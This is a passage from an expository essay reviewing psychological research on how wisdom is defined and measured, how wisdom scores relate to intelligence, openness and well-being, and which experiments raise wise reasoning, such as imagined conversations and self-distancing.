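Igor Grossmann, who led the research on what people mean by "rational" and "reasonable", has developed a measure that depends less on expert knowledge than the Berlin paradigm does. Participants read short descriptions of personal or societal conflicts and say how they think events will unfold and why. Trained raters score the answers for four features of wise reasoning: recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, seeing other people's perspectives, expecting uncertainty and change, and looking for ways to reconcile different perspectives, for instance through compromise.

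A participant asked about two friends in conflict over an unpaid loan would score well for saying that she doesn't know what they agreed at the start, that the borrower may be more embarrassed than dishonest, that the two could be friends again in a year, and that repayment in instalments might satisfy both. She would score badly for saying that the borrower is a cheat and the friendship is over. The better answer requires no special knowledge of debt or friendship.

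Grossmann and his colleagues, among others, think wisdom varies with the situation, so they measure it in a specific one. In their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, people recall a recent conflict of their own and answer 21 questions about what they did, such as whether they tried to see it from the other person's point of view or double-checked whether the other person might be right. This is still self-report, but people may remember one occasion better than they can judge their general character.

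Wise reasoning includes considering other people's views, but a person can do this without wishing them well. A skilled negotiator who wants to get as much as possible out of a supplier will also try to see the supplier's point of view, allow for changes in the market and suggest a compromise. If he describes the conflict to a researcher in those terms, he will probably score well on wise reasoning.

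### Asking people about themselves

Monika Ardelt took a different approach. According to Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, she was dissatisfied with the laborious scoring of the Berlin paradigm, and also with its focus on knowledge. She thought wisdom belonged to whole persons and had to include concern for others. Her Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale is a questionnaire of 39 items on three dimensions of personality:

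- The cognitive dimension is a desire to understand life, especially oneself and other people. Someone who agrees that "ignorance is bliss" loses marks for it.
- The reflective dimension is a willingness to look at events from several perspectives and get past one's own bias. Someone who says that things often go wrong for them through no fault of their own loses marks here.
- The compassionate dimension, which Ardelt at first called affective, is sympathetic love for others. One item asks whether people sometimes feel compassion for everyone.

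Despite its label, Ardelt's cognitive dimension is a thinking disposition, not an ability of the kind that IQ tests measure.

Other questionnaires cover more of the personality. People taking Jeffrey Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale report whether they have had to make many important decisions, can regulate their emotions and can chuckle at their own embarrassments. Those taking the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory report whether they feel part of a greater whole and whether their peace of mind is easily upset. A cheerful person with a religious temperament might score well on both but not be able to help the suicidal friend much.

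Questionnaires are cheap and quick to score. Their main weakness, as Glück and Weststrate point out, is that wise people are supposed to know their own faults. They may therefore describe themselves less favourably than foolish people who are unaware of theirs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people may also give answers that make them look good. And most questionnaires ask how people typically behave, whereas wisdom matters most in rare crises.

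Performance measures don't rely on people's opinions of themselves, but they show only what people can say about someone else's problem when they are calm. A marriage counsellor might give balanced advice in a laboratory and then shout at her husband that evening. Researchers have tried to address this by interviewing participants about the hardest events of their own lives, or by showing them videos of real couples discussing their problems. Staudinger and others distinguish general wisdom, about life and people, from personal wisdom, about oneself, and have built a separate interview for personal wisdom.

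Researchers can't settle which measure of wisdom is best by looking at results, though they could for most other kinds of expertise. In firefighting, an example Glück and Weststrate give, an expert gets the fire under control safely and efficiently. But they argue that a decision can be wise even if it turns out badly because the situation was hopeless. Scores on the different wisdom measures also correlate only weakly, so a study's findings can depend heavily on which measure the researchers chose.

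### The Common Wisdom Model

In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to try to agree on a definition, drawing on a survey of scientists in the field. Ten of them, including Ardelt, set out the resulting Common Wisdom Model the following year in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020). They defined wisdom as the morally grounded application of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to reasoning and problem-solving. The model's two main components are moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition, the kind that helps people deal with several points of view. Sternberg's commentary *The Missing Links* (2020) lists four parts of perspectival metacognition: balancing viewpoints, humility about what one knows, adapting to context and considering multiple perspectives.

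The model's proponents illustrate it with the example of a man who must catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding. He has no ticket, and the only way to get one is to steal it from a distracted passenger who looks rich enough not to mind. An unwise person would apply only the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one would also consider that missing the wedding might be disloyal to the friend.

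Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, doubt that this example involves metacognition. Someone in a burger bar who weighs taste against health is comparing two considerations, but he isn't necessarily thinking about his own thoughts. They also ask how the man with the rings would come to think of loyalty. Most likely he would imagine how his friend would feel, which requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The model's proponents had deliberately left theory of mind out of their definition of metacognition. Lees and Young would include it, and they predict that wise people judge others' thoughts and feelings more accurately. They knew of no study that had tested this directly. Even if the prediction is true, such accuracy is useful to anyone who deals with people, including swindlers.

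Lees and Young's other objection is that the model's proponents describe the relation between metacognition and moral aspirations in three different ways. Sometimes they write as if the two were independent, sometimes as if moral aspirations led people to use metacognition, and sometimes as if people needed metacognition before they could act on moral aspirations at all. According to Lees and Young, if the two were independent, people with high moral aspirations and poor metacognition would do harm with the best of intentions, and people with excellent metacognition and low moral aspirations would be Machiavellian manipulators. If one component produces the other, such people should be rare. The definition doesn't settle which account is true, because it only requires a wise person to have both components.

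The journal published nine critical commentaries alongside the model. Kristjánsson and colleagues identify two recurring complaints, that the model neglected emotion and that it was vague about morality. The model's proponents addressed the second complaint in their reply, *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (2020), discussing what morality means for wisdom and how it relates to metacognition. But Grossmann has conceded that the model's idea of moral grounding is "underspecified".

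The wedding example shows why this is a problem. The man can see that honesty and loyalty both matter, but he still doesn't know whether to take the ticket.

#### Emotion

Glück and Weststrate have since offered a model that gives emotion a larger role. In their account, people act wisely in a crisis only if they combine knowledge, metacognition and self-reflection with three non-cognitive qualities: an open, exploratory attitude, concern for others and the ability to regulate their emotions. Without these qualities, people can't make full use of what they know. The marriage counsellor, for example, can't use her knowledge while she is furious. Someone who is calm and kind but understands little about people won't act wisely either.

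Kristjánsson and colleagues draw on Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom, or phronesis, from cleverness. Cleverness is skill at finding the means to whatever goal a person has, so whether it is admirable or unscrupulous depends on the goal. It is very close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. Phronesis includes cleverness, but it also requires good motives and involves deciding between virtues when they conflict, as honesty and loyalty do on the railway platform.

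In Kristjánsson and colleagues' account, phronesis shapes a person's emotions without suppressing them. Someone who sees a cruel man get what he deserves may feel both pity and satisfaction, and phronesis helps her decide how far each is justified. It can also change what she wants. Adults can reflect on the good habits they picked up unthinkingly as children and come to choose honesty, say, for its own sake. Kristjánsson and colleagues think this gives them a new desire in place of the old one. The researchers therefore reject the view, which they associate with David Hume, that reasoning plays no part in choosing one's ultimate ends. But their account doesn't imply that reasoning alone would produce good ends, because the adult's reflection starts from habits she learned through a decent upbringing.

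#### Leaving morality out

There is a reasonable case for keeping morality out of the definition of wisdom. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, who oppose doing so, positive psychologists (who study human strengths and flourishing) treat wisdom as one virtue among many and don't use it to settle conflicts between the others. These psychologists usually argue that people disagree about how to resolve such conflicts, so a psychologist who gave wisdom that role would no longer be doing science. Judges who had to score moral aspirations would face the same difficulty. For example, a judge who disapproves of divorce and one who doesn't may disagree about whether advice to leave an unhappy marriage comes from good motives.

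A definition of wisdom that includes morality can also hide how morality relates to the other parts of wisdom. Suppose psychologists want to know whether people who see many perspectives are kinder than people who don't. They can't find out from a single wisdom score that combines the two traits. They need to measure each trait separately and check whether they are correlated.

However, a definition without morality differs from how people ordinarily use the word "wise". In Sternberg's surveys, people listed fairness and concern for others among the traits of a wise person, and few would call the swindler wise. Psychologists who leave morality out could avoid this problem by naming their measure after what it scores, such as "perspective-taking" or "knowledge of life".

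### How far each definition requires good goals

The definitions agree fairly well about humility and perspective. They differ much more about what a wise person must want:

| Definition | What makes someone wise | Are good goals required? |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin paradigm | Knowledge of life, attention to context, tolerance of other values, handling of uncertainty | Expected of wise people, but not scored |
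| Wise reasoning | Humility, other perspectives, expectation of change, search for compromise | No, though attention to others' views counts |
| Ardelt's three dimensions | Desire to understand, reflection, compassion | Partly, through compassion that people report in themselves |
| Balance theory | Solutions that balance interests over the short and long term | Yes, a common good |
| Common Wisdom Model | Metacognition with moral aspirations | Yes, but loosely defined |
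| Phronesis | Good judgement and good motives in the particular situation | Yes |

Ardelt's scale is an intermediate case because a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. If a researcher averages the three dimensions on a scale from 1 to 5, someone who gets 5 for wanting to understand, 5 for reflection and 1 for compassion scores about 3.7 overall, the same as someone who gets 4, 4 and 3. In the balance theory, by contrast, no amount of understanding makes up for indifference to the common good.

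Whether a very intelligent being would have to be wise therefore depends on the definition of wisdom. Such a being would quite plausibly be wise in the Berlin sense, since intelligence helps people acquire expert knowledge of most subjects. But the machine that makes titanium cubes could give a superb answer about the 15-year-old girl and still go on making cubes. It would not be wise in the balance theory's sense, because it doesn't pursue a common good. Including good goals in the definition makes it harder to qualify as wise, but doesn't change what intelligent beings want.

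The definitions of wisdom with the strictest requirements for people's goals have produced the fewest scores. Baltes and Staudinger found the balance theory largely untested in 2000, and Kristjánsson and colleagues admitted in 2021 that phronesis had yet to generate quantitative research of the usual standard. Most data on wisdom come from performance measures that give no direct credit for good goals, or from questionnaires in which people assess their own goals.

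## Correlations between wisdom scores and intelligence

People with higher intelligence scores tend to give answers to difficult life problems that psychologists rate as slightly wiser. This correlation is weaker than the one between intelligence and rational thinking, and it mostly disappears when people describe their own wisdom in a questionnaire. These correlations are hard to interpret because different measures of wisdom agree poorly with one another.

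### A study of 125 Berliners

The most detailed evidence comes from the group that developed the Berlin paradigm. Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997), in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, studied 125 adults from the Berlin area. They asked a survey company for as varied a sample as possible, and the participants were aged 19 to 87 and included farmers, students, civil servants and unemployed people. Each participant thought aloud about three problems: the suicidal friend, the unfulfilled plans, and a 14-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. Ten trained raters, two for each of the five Berlin criteria, each read all 375 answers.

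The participants also took 12 tests, which yielded 33 scales. The researchers sorted these into measures of intelligence, measures of personality, and measures of what they called the interface between the two. The interface group covered creativity, social intelligence and cognitive style, which is how people prefer to use their abilities. Anyone who checks 33 correlations will probably find one or two that look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard (the Bonferroni correction). Eleven scales met it, including these ten:

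| Scale | Group | Correlation with wisdom score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Intelligence | .34 |
| Raven's Matrices | Intelligence | .29 |
| Practical knowledge | Intelligence | .24 |
| Openness to experience | Personality | .42 |
| Personal growth | Personality | .29 |
| Interest in other people's needs and motives | Personality | .28 |
| Creativity | Interface | .37 |
| Judicial style (evaluating and comparing) | Interface | .25 |
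| Conservative style (keeping to rules, avoiding ambiguity) | Interface | −.36 |
| Oligarchic style (feeling torn between several goals) | Interface | −.38 |

Of the intelligence tests, vocabulary had the highest correlation with wisdom, .34, which means the two scores share 12% of their variance. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people with above-average vocabularies would have above-average wisdom scores. The fourth intelligence test, which measured speed at copying symbols, did not correlate significantly with wisdom.

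Staudinger and her colleagues expected wisdom to depend more on acquired knowledge than on raw reasoning, and they describe their results as showing this, but the evidence is weak. Practical knowledge correlated less with wisdom than Raven's Matrices did, and a difference between .34 and .29 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 125.

Measurement error and restriction of range do not seem to explain why the correlations are so low. The overall wisdom score had a reliability of .93. If the vocabulary test's reliability were .85, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation of .34 only to about .38. Restriction of range is unlikely to matter much in such a varied sample.

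Some of the other correlations are almost built into the scoring. The Berlin raters give high marks for tolerating different values and coping with uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that people who dislike ambiguity score lower and people who are open to experience score higher.

### How much intelligence adds to the other measures

When each group of measures was used alone, the four intelligence tests explained 16% of the variance in wisdom scores, the 12 personality scales 30% and the 17 interface scales 40%. The researchers then dropped the scales that added little, which left ten: two for intelligence (vocabulary and Raven's), two for personality and six for the interface. The two intelligence tests still explained 15% on their own, and the ten scales together explained 40%.

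These percentages can't be added up, because the groups overlap. Similarly, a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms each predict its price quite well, but large houses have more bedrooms, so the number of bedrooms adds little if you already know the floor area. Most of what the two measures explain about the price is shared between them.

Commonality analysis separates what each group explains alone from what it shares with the others. To find the share unique to intelligence, the researchers fit one model with all three groups and another without intelligence, and take the difference:

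unique share of intelligence = 40% (all ten scales) − 38% (the eight others) = 2%

Similar subtractions, with other groups left out, give the remaining shares:

| Source of explained variance | Share of all variance in wisdom scores |
|---|---|
| Interface only | 15% |
| Intelligence only | 2% |
| Personality only | 2% |
| All three groups | 9% |
| Personality and interface | 8% |
| Intelligence and interface | 2% |
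| Intelligence and personality | 2% |

The four rows that involve intelligence add up to the 15% that intelligence explained alone. So the personality and interface measures also provide most of the information that an intelligence test gives about someone's wisdom score. Staudinger and colleagues conclude that their wisdom measure is not just another test of cognitive ability, and these results support that conclusion.

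The 2% figure may understate how much intelligence contributes to wisdom. Intelligent people may become more open to new ideas because they find them easier to follow, and this openness may then make them wiser. In that case intelligence would have an important influence on wisdom, but commonality analysis would put most of that influence in the shared rows. The study measured everything within about two months, so it can't establish which trait came first.

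The results also depend on how the researchers grouped the tests. In one of the creativity tasks, participants had 90 seconds to produce as many words as possible with a given ending. Many psychologists would call this a test of verbal fluency and count it as part of intelligence. If the researchers had put creativity in the intelligence group, intelligence would probably have had a larger unique share and the interface a smaller one.

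The interface group also had an advantage because it contained more scales. In a sample of 125, we would expect 17 scales unrelated to wisdom to explain about 14% of the variance by chance, and four such scales only 3%. The standard adjustment for this reduces the figures from 16% to about 13% for intelligence, from 30% to 23% for personality and from 40% to 30% for the interface, so the order stays the same. The researchers also repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample and found the same pattern.

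The 33 scales together left about half of the variance in wisdom scores unexplained. To check whether this was more than noise, Staudinger and her colleagues used people's scores on two of the problems to predict their score on the third. Once the scales were accounted for, the other two scores explained a further 7% of the variance for the suicide problem, 24% for the problem about unfulfilled plans and 25% for the family problem. So the three problems have something in common that the 33 scales didn't measure. That could be wisdom, but it could also be a way of talking that the raters liked.

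### The average across studies

Thirty years of research have produced many correlations between wisdom and intelligence, some of them close to zero. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022) combined them in a meta-analysis, *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*. They expected performance measures of wisdom to correlate more strongly with intelligence than questionnaires would. Performance measures present hard problems that prompt people to do their best, as IQ tests do, whereas questionnaires cover how people usually think, feel and behave. The distinction between best and usual performance is worth taking seriously because, among supermarket cashiers, top speed barely predicted normal speed.

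As expected, intelligence correlated at .15 on average with performance measures of wisdom (about 2% shared variance) and did not reliably correlate with wisdom questionnaires. If the wisdom measures had a typical reliability of .85 and the intelligence tests one of .80, correcting for measurement error would raise the .15 correlation to about .18.

This average is roughly half of what the Berlin study found, probably partly because the studies differ in quality and method. To save money, some researchers collect written answers instead of interviews, and some have untrained readers give each answer a single mark for wisdom. Dong and colleagues consider this a valid shortcut, since untrained and trained readers agree moderately to strongly, but a shorter, rougher measure still contains more noise. The measures also differ in content. Glück and Weststrate point out that those focused on the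 cognitive parts of wisdom correlate more with intelligence, while those focused on the other parts correlate more with things like values and well-being.

Openness to experience was more consistently related to wisdom than intelligence was, because it correlated with both performance measures and questionnaires. Open people like new ideas and unfamiliar points of view, so openness resembles a thinking disposition more than an ability. Judging by these averages, wisdom is more consistently related to how people are inclined to think than to how well they do on intelligence tests.

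### How far wisdom measures agree

Dong and colleagues note that different measures of wisdom usually correlate at only .20 to .40. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) examined this problem by giving four of the measures to 170 people in the Austrian province of Carinthia. Forty-seven had been nominated as wise by people who answered newspaper and radio appeals, and the other 123 came mostly from a random sample of the population. To save costs, the researchers scored the Berlin interviews of only 94 participants, on the single problem of unfulfilled plans.

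| | Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | Berlin paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | .26 | | | |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | .50 | .58 | | |
| Berlin paradigm | .23 | .25 | .30 | |
| Inductive reasoning | −.15 | .22 | −.02 | .10 |
| Vocabulary | .18 | .14 | .12 | .13 |
| Openness to experience | .41 | .59 | .44 | .37 |
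| Empathy | .39 | .26 | .28 | −.01 |

The Self-Assessed and Three-Dimensional scales are both wisdom questionnaires, but they share only about 7% of their variance. Their reliabilities are good (.90 and .86), so correcting for measurement error raises their correlation only from .26 to .30. The researchers factor-analyzed all the subscales and found three factors, which largely matched the Self-Assessed scale, the Three-Dimensional scale and the Berlin paradigm. These factors correlated with one another at only .11 to .17.

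Measurement error may affect the Berlin scores more than their reliability of .85 suggests. That figure measures how consistently the ten ratings of each person's answer ranked people. It doesn't measure whether someone who spoke wisely about unfulfilled plans would do as well on another problem the following week. If the reliability across problems and occasions were only .50, correcting for this error would raise the correlation with the Self-Assessed scale from .23 to about .34, which is still low for two tests of the same trait.

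The Berlin paradigm just about passes Campbell and Fiske's test of discriminant validity against intelligence, because it correlated more with the wisdom questionnaires (.23 to .30) than with the two intelligence tests (.10 and .13). It fails the test against openness, because it correlated more with an openness questionnaire (.37) than with any wisdom questionnaire. The Three-Dimensional scale also correlated slightly more with openness than with any other wisdom measure. Wisdom may therefore be harder to distinguish from openness than from intelligence.

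The correlations between intelligence and the Berlin scores were statistically significant in Berlin but not in Austria. The studies don't really conflict, because with about 94 people, the 95% confidence interval around the Austrian correlation of .10 runs from about −.10 to .30. That just includes the .29 that the Berlin researchers found for a similar reasoning test.

Among the questionnaires, only the Three-Dimensional scale correlated positively with reasoning. Its total score correlated at .22, mainly because of two of its dimensions. The cognitive dimension (wanting to understand life) correlated at .31 with inductive reasoning and the reflective dimension at .29, but compassion was not significantly related to it. The Self-Assessed scale had a small negative correlation with reasoning, which was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age.

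### Whether raters reward fluent talkers

Berlin scores are based on transcripts of people talking, so well-spoken people may get higher marks than equally wise people who struggle to find words. This alone could explain part of the correlation with intelligence.

Several results fit the suspicion. Of the intelligence tests in the Berlin study, vocabulary had the highest correlation with wisdom, and the creativity score, which included a word-production task, had an even higher one. In Austria, people nominated as wise had larger vocabularies and more education than the controls, but they were no better at inductive reasoning. They also averaged 3.17 on the Berlin paradigm, against 2.62 for the controls. When Glück and colleagues adjusted for education and vocabulary, the variance in Berlin scores explained by being a nominee fell from 6.4% to 4.6% and was only marginally significant. The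 same adjustment barely changed the nominees' lead on the three questionnaires.

However, vocabulary explains only 12% of the variance in the Berlin scores, so most of the differences between people must come from something else. Staudinger and her colleagues also report that the group differences they had predicted in earlier studies, such as the advantage of clinical psychologists, remained after they controlled for verbal ability. Untrained readers' judgements of an answer's wisdom also correlated at .79 with its scores on the five criteria. This result is weaker evidence, since a fluent speaker may impress trained and untrained readers for the same reasons.

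A vocabulary test is also a poor measure of fluency, because someone may know many words and still say very little. Answer length would be a more direct measure. Staudinger and her colleagues counted the words in every answer, but they don't report whether longer answers scored higher. Researchers could test how much fluency matters fairly easily by rewriting each answer as a list of its points, in plain language, and having new raters score the lists. If the correlation with vocabulary then fell sharply, much of it would have been due to style.

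Fluency could also explain part of the correlation between scores on the three Berlin problems. Each rater scored the same criterion for all three problems, so a rater who favored eloquence would have given eloquent participants higher scores on all three. That would make the total score more reliable and make wisdom appear more distinct from other traits.

### Whether wisdom requires a minimum of intelligence

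Staudinger and her colleagues call basic reasoning ability a "fundamental precondition" for insight into difficult life problems. Their correlations can't establish this, because a correlation doesn't show whether such insight requires a minimum level of reasoning ability.

Necessary condition analysis looks for such limits. Imagine a scatterplot with one dot per person, intelligence along the bottom and wisdom up the side. The upper-left corner is where people of low intelligence and high wisdom would be. If high wisdom requires some intelligence, this corner will be empty. The researcher draws a line along the upper edge of the dots, called the ceiling, and measures the empty area above it. The effect size, *d*, is this area divided by the whole area in which dots could have appeared:

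*d* = empty area ÷ total area

In an invented example, intelligence scores run from 70 to 130 and wisdom scores from 1 to 7, so the total area is 60 × 6 = 360. Nobody with an intelligence score of 70 scores above 4 for wisdom, and this ceiling rises steadily to 7 at an intelligence score of 100. The empty area above the ceiling is a triangle of ½ × 30 × 3 = 45, so *d* is 45 ÷ 360, or about .13. The ceiling also gives the minimum intelligence score needed for a given level of wisdom, such as 90 for a wisdom score of 6.

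Any number of people could score 130 for intelligence and 1 for wisdom without changing the result, because the calculation doesn't use the lower-right corner of the plot, where they would be. This is what "necessary but not sufficient" means. Mengxi Dong and Marc Fournier, two of the three researchers behind the meta-analysis, applied the method to 298 participants in 2022 and described intelligence this way. The phrase doesn't mean that the required minimum is high, that more intelligence makes people wiser once they have reached it, or that most intelligent people are wise.

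In a sample of that size, the extreme corner would often be empty even if wisdom required no intelligence. If the two traits were unrelated, the chance that a given person is in both the lowest 5% for intelligence and the highest 5% for wisdom would be .05 × .05, or 1 in 400. In a group of 298, we would expect fewer than one such person, and about 47% of the time there would be none.

Researchers can partly deal with this by shuffling the wisdom scores among the participants thousands of times and checking how often the empty corner is as large as in the real data. But shuffling removes any relation between the two traits. If they are moderately correlated, the corner will be emptier in the real data than in the shuffled data, whether or not there is a strict minimum. An unusually empty corner is therefore good evidence that the traits are related, but much weaker evidence of a minimum. Measurement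 error can also hide a real minimum, since one clever person who slept badly before the intelligence test could fill the corner.

Even if intelligence does limit wisdom scores, the limit might come from the test rather than from wisdom itself. Scoring well on a spoken or written performance measure takes some intelligence, because a person has to understand the problem, keep several considerations in mind and put them into words. The grandmother who says only "No, but let's find out what's wrong" could score low because of how she talks. To rule this out, researchers would need a measure of wisdom that depends less on language, such as reports from people she has helped.

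A minimum level of intelligence for wisdom is still plausible, since it is hard to see how someone could balance several people's interests without being able to keep them in mind. This argument rests on what wisdom involves, and the scatterplots add only modest support.

### Wise answers and concern for others

The Berlin criteria give no marks for good intentions, but Glück and her colleagues' study provides some evidence on whether people with high scores have them anyway. The Berlin score correlated at −.01 with a questionnaire on empathic concern, which measures sympathy for people in difficulty. The three wisdom questionnaires correlated with empathic concern at .26 to .39.

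Part of this contrast comes from the method, since people can flatter themselves on both kinds of questionnaire, and the Three-Dimensional scale includes a section on compassion. Still, the Berlin score correlated with other questionnaires in the same study, at .37 with openness and .27 with skill in handling other people's emotions, but not with sympathy. The sample was small, so a true correlation with sympathy of up to about .19 would fit the data, but a strong one would not.

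In the Berlin study, people with higher wisdom scores tended to be more interested in others' needs and motives (a correlation of .28), an interest that can be used to help people or to exploit them. Neither of the two social intelligence questionnaires strongly predicted wisdom scores, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that wisdom might depend less on social skill than on the values behind it, particularly concern for the good of others, but the later result for empathy does not support this.

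Values have also been hard to connect with wisdom scores. *Wisdom and value orientations* compares six measures of wisdom with the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate how important various values are to them. Two of the six correlated positively with benevolence and two with universalism, roughly a concern for all people and for nature. Two correlated negatively with valuing power. But of the 12 significant results, six came from the Three-Dimensional scale and five from the Self-Transcendence Inventory, both of which are questionnaires. An interview about a difficult event produced one, and the other three measures produced none. Whether wise people have better values seems to depend on how researchers measure wisdom.

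### Well-being

Ritchie argues that a new test should predict something existing tests don't, and this standard applies to wisdom as much as to rationality. Wisdom researchers have studied well-being more than any other outcome. Dong and colleagues found that both performance measures and questionnaires of wisdom correlated with happiness and with people's sense that they were growing and fulfilling their potential. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality* goes further and says that wise reasoning has a range of unique benefits for well-being.

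The evidence is mixed, however. *Looking Beyond Linear* reports that Charlotte Mickler and Ursula Staudinger found no correlation between well-being and their interview measure of personal wisdom. In the Austrian study, self-acceptance correlated at .37 with the Three-Dimensional scale and at .00 with the Berlin paradigm. Questionnaire measures of wisdom are more likely to correlate with well-being, because someone in a good mood will probably describe both their life and their character more favourably. The Self-Transcendence Inventory, for example, has an item on whether one's peace of mind is easily upset, which could just as well appear in a test of well-being.

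Correlations with well-being also can't show that wisdom causes it, because people may find it easier to consider someone else's point of view when their own lives are going well.

### Wisdom and rational thinking

The Berlin and Austrian studies did not include problems like the bat and ball or the virus test. The closest measure was the Matching Familiar Figures Test, which the Berlin participants took. They saw a picture and had to find the identical one among six similar pictures, and the researchers compared the number of correct choices with how long people took to answer. Like the Cognitive Reflection Test, it identifies people who accept the first answer that looks right. Performance on the test did not correlate significantly with wisdom.

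Staudinger and her colleagues attribute this to a difference between the tasks. The picture test forces people to trade speed against accuracy, whereas they could take as long as they liked over the life problems. Another possible reason is that thinking aloud for several minutes in front of an interviewer already makes people stop and reflect, so a habit of doing so unprompted would give them little advantage. Stanovich's distinction between ability and inclination suggests that such a habit would matter more in ordinary life, when nobody prompts them to reflect.

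Some self-reported habits of thought did correlate with the Berlin scores. The judicial style, a preference for evaluating and comparing, correlated at .25. In Austria, the cognitive dimension of the Three-Dimensional scale, which reflects a willingness to think hard about difficult matters, correlated with most of the five Berlin criteria. Stanovich places thinking dispositions like these in the reflective mind, so there is some reason to expect people with high wisdom scores to reason more rationally too.

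A direct comparison of wisdom and rationality would need careful design, because tests of the two should correlate a little simply because both draw on intelligence. Vocabulary and pattern tests together correlated at .39 with wisdom in the Berlin study, and similar tests correlated at .41 with rational thinking in the study by Toplak and colleagues. If wisdom and rationality had only intelligence in common, they should correlate at about .39 × .41, or .16. A study would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Only a correlation clearly above .16 would suggest that the two share something besides intelligence.

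Myside bias would be the most useful part of rationality to compare with wisdom, since intelligence hardly reduces it. If people with high wisdom scores judged evidence against their own side more fairly, the scores would measure something valuable that IQ tests miss. If they didn't, that would suggest people can describe other points of view well in an interview but give them no weight when their own opinions are at stake.

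## Experiments that raise or lower wise reasoning

Correlations compare different people, so they can't show whether a person's wisdom changes while their intelligence stays the same. Experiments come closer because researchers assign people at random to different settings, which makes the groups about equally intelligent on average, and then compare how wisely they answer. If a ten-minute change of setting raises wisdom scores, differences in intelligence can't be the reason.

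The experiments show that scores for wise reasoning depend on something besides intelligence. This alone doesn't prove that wisdom and intelligence are separate capacities, because scores can change when the underlying ability doesn't. A noisy exam room, for example, lowers marks in mathematics without making the students worse mathematicians. The details of the experiments give some idea of what else affects the scores.

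### Talking a problem over

In the standard Berlin interview, people hear a difficult life problem and start thinking aloud at once. Outside the laboratory, they often ask someone for advice first, or imagine what that person would say. Staudinger and Baltes (1996), in *Interactive Minds*, tested whether this helps. They recruited 122 pairs of people who already knew each other, 244 participants aged 20 to 70, and measured how well each did on wisdom problems. They then assigned the participants at random to five settings, which Staudinger and Joos (2000), in *Interactive Minds*, a later article with the same main title, describe in detail:

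| Setting | Before answering | Wisdom scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, then time alone | 10 minutes discussing the problem with the partner, then 5 minutes alone | About one standard deviation above the standard interview |
| Imagined conversation | 10 minutes alone, considering what people whose advice they valued might say | About one standard deviation above the standard interview |
| Thinking alone | 10 minutes alone with the problem | Significantly below the two settings above |
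| Conversation only | 10 minutes discussing the problem with the partner | No better than the standard interview |
| Standard interview | Nothing | Used for comparison |

A gain of one standard deviation is large, enough to move an average person in the standard interview to about the 84th percentile. By comparison, vocabulary correlated at .34 with wisdom in the study of 125 Berliners, so people one standard deviation above average in vocabulary scored only about a third of a standard deviation above average in wisdom. However, each setting had only about 49 people, so the true gain could easily be somewhat larger or smaller than measured.

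The most informative comparison is between the imagined conversation and thinking alone. Both groups spent ten minutes by themselves and nobody gave either of them any new information, so the difference must come from the instruction to consider what other people would say. (The website Evidence-Based Wisdom, in *The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm*, credits solitary reflection with almost the same gain as conversation, but this contradicts Staudinger and Joos's account.)

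More surprisingly, a real conversation did not help people who had to answer immediately afterwards. Staudinger and Joos think these people needed time to work the other person's ideas into their own. They point to studies of children who solve problems together, in which the improvement appears later, when the child works alone. The five minutes alone can't have produced the whole gain, since ten minutes alone without a conversation helped much less. According to Baltes and Staudinger, older adults gained more than younger ones from talking to a real partner, although training rarely helps older people more.

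The gains may also have arisen because the instruction, in effect, told people what the judges wanted. Berlin judges give marks for taking account of different values and circumstances, and a person who has just imagined the opinions of a grandmother, a priest and a divorced friend has plenty of these to mention. That wouldn't make the gains spurious, because considering other opinions is part of what most psychologists mean by wisdom, but it leaves open whether people would act any more wisely afterwards.

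In 2002 Susanne Böhmig-Krumhaar, Staudinger and Baltes tried to raise one of the five Berlin criteria, value relativism. Their study, *Mehr Toleranz tut Not* ("More tolerance is needed"), involved 32 adults in their twenties and 32 in their sixties. The researchers adapted the method of loci, a memory technique in which people attach what they want to remember to places along a familiar route. Participants imagined travelling round the world on a cloud before they answered. According to Evidence-Based Wisdom, this raised their relativism scores and, as a result, their overall wisdom scores.

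The researchers called their technique "knowledge-activating", which seems right, because imagining a journey on a cloud teaches people little about other cultures. The participants presumably already knew that people elsewhere live by different values, and the journey brought this to mind when it was useful.

### One's own problems and other people's

King Solomon's subjects travelled far to ask for his advice, but his decisions about his own life helped to ruin his kingdom. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) compares him with Solomon Wachtler, an American judge who wrote landmark opinions protecting people from spousal abuse. Wachtler later went to prison for harassing his former mistress and threatening to kidnap her daughter. Grossmann and Kross ran three experiments to test whether people in general reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's.

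In one experiment, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined that a partner had admitted to sleeping with a close friend. Half imagined this happening to them, and half imagined it happening to their best friend. They then rated, for example, how important it was to look for a compromise and how far they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also listed ways the situation might develop. Those who thought about a friend's relationship scored more than one standard deviation higher for wise reasoning.

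Some of this difference may be reasonable. One question was how important it was to have more information about the circumstances, and people know less about a friend's relationship than about their own. Someone who doesn't want to compromise with an unfaithful partner may also have good reasons. Still, a betrayed person who can think of only one outcome is probably missing something that a friend would see.

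Grossmann and Kross suspected that distance from the problem made the difference, so people should reason better about their own problems when they view them as an outsider would. They had already found some evidence for this in *Boosting wisdom* (2012). In one experiment, college seniors and recent graduates who had failed to find work during a recession discussed their career prospects. Some imagined events unfolding before their own eyes, and others imagined watching as a distant observer. The second group more often acknowledged the limits of their knowledge and the likelihood of change.

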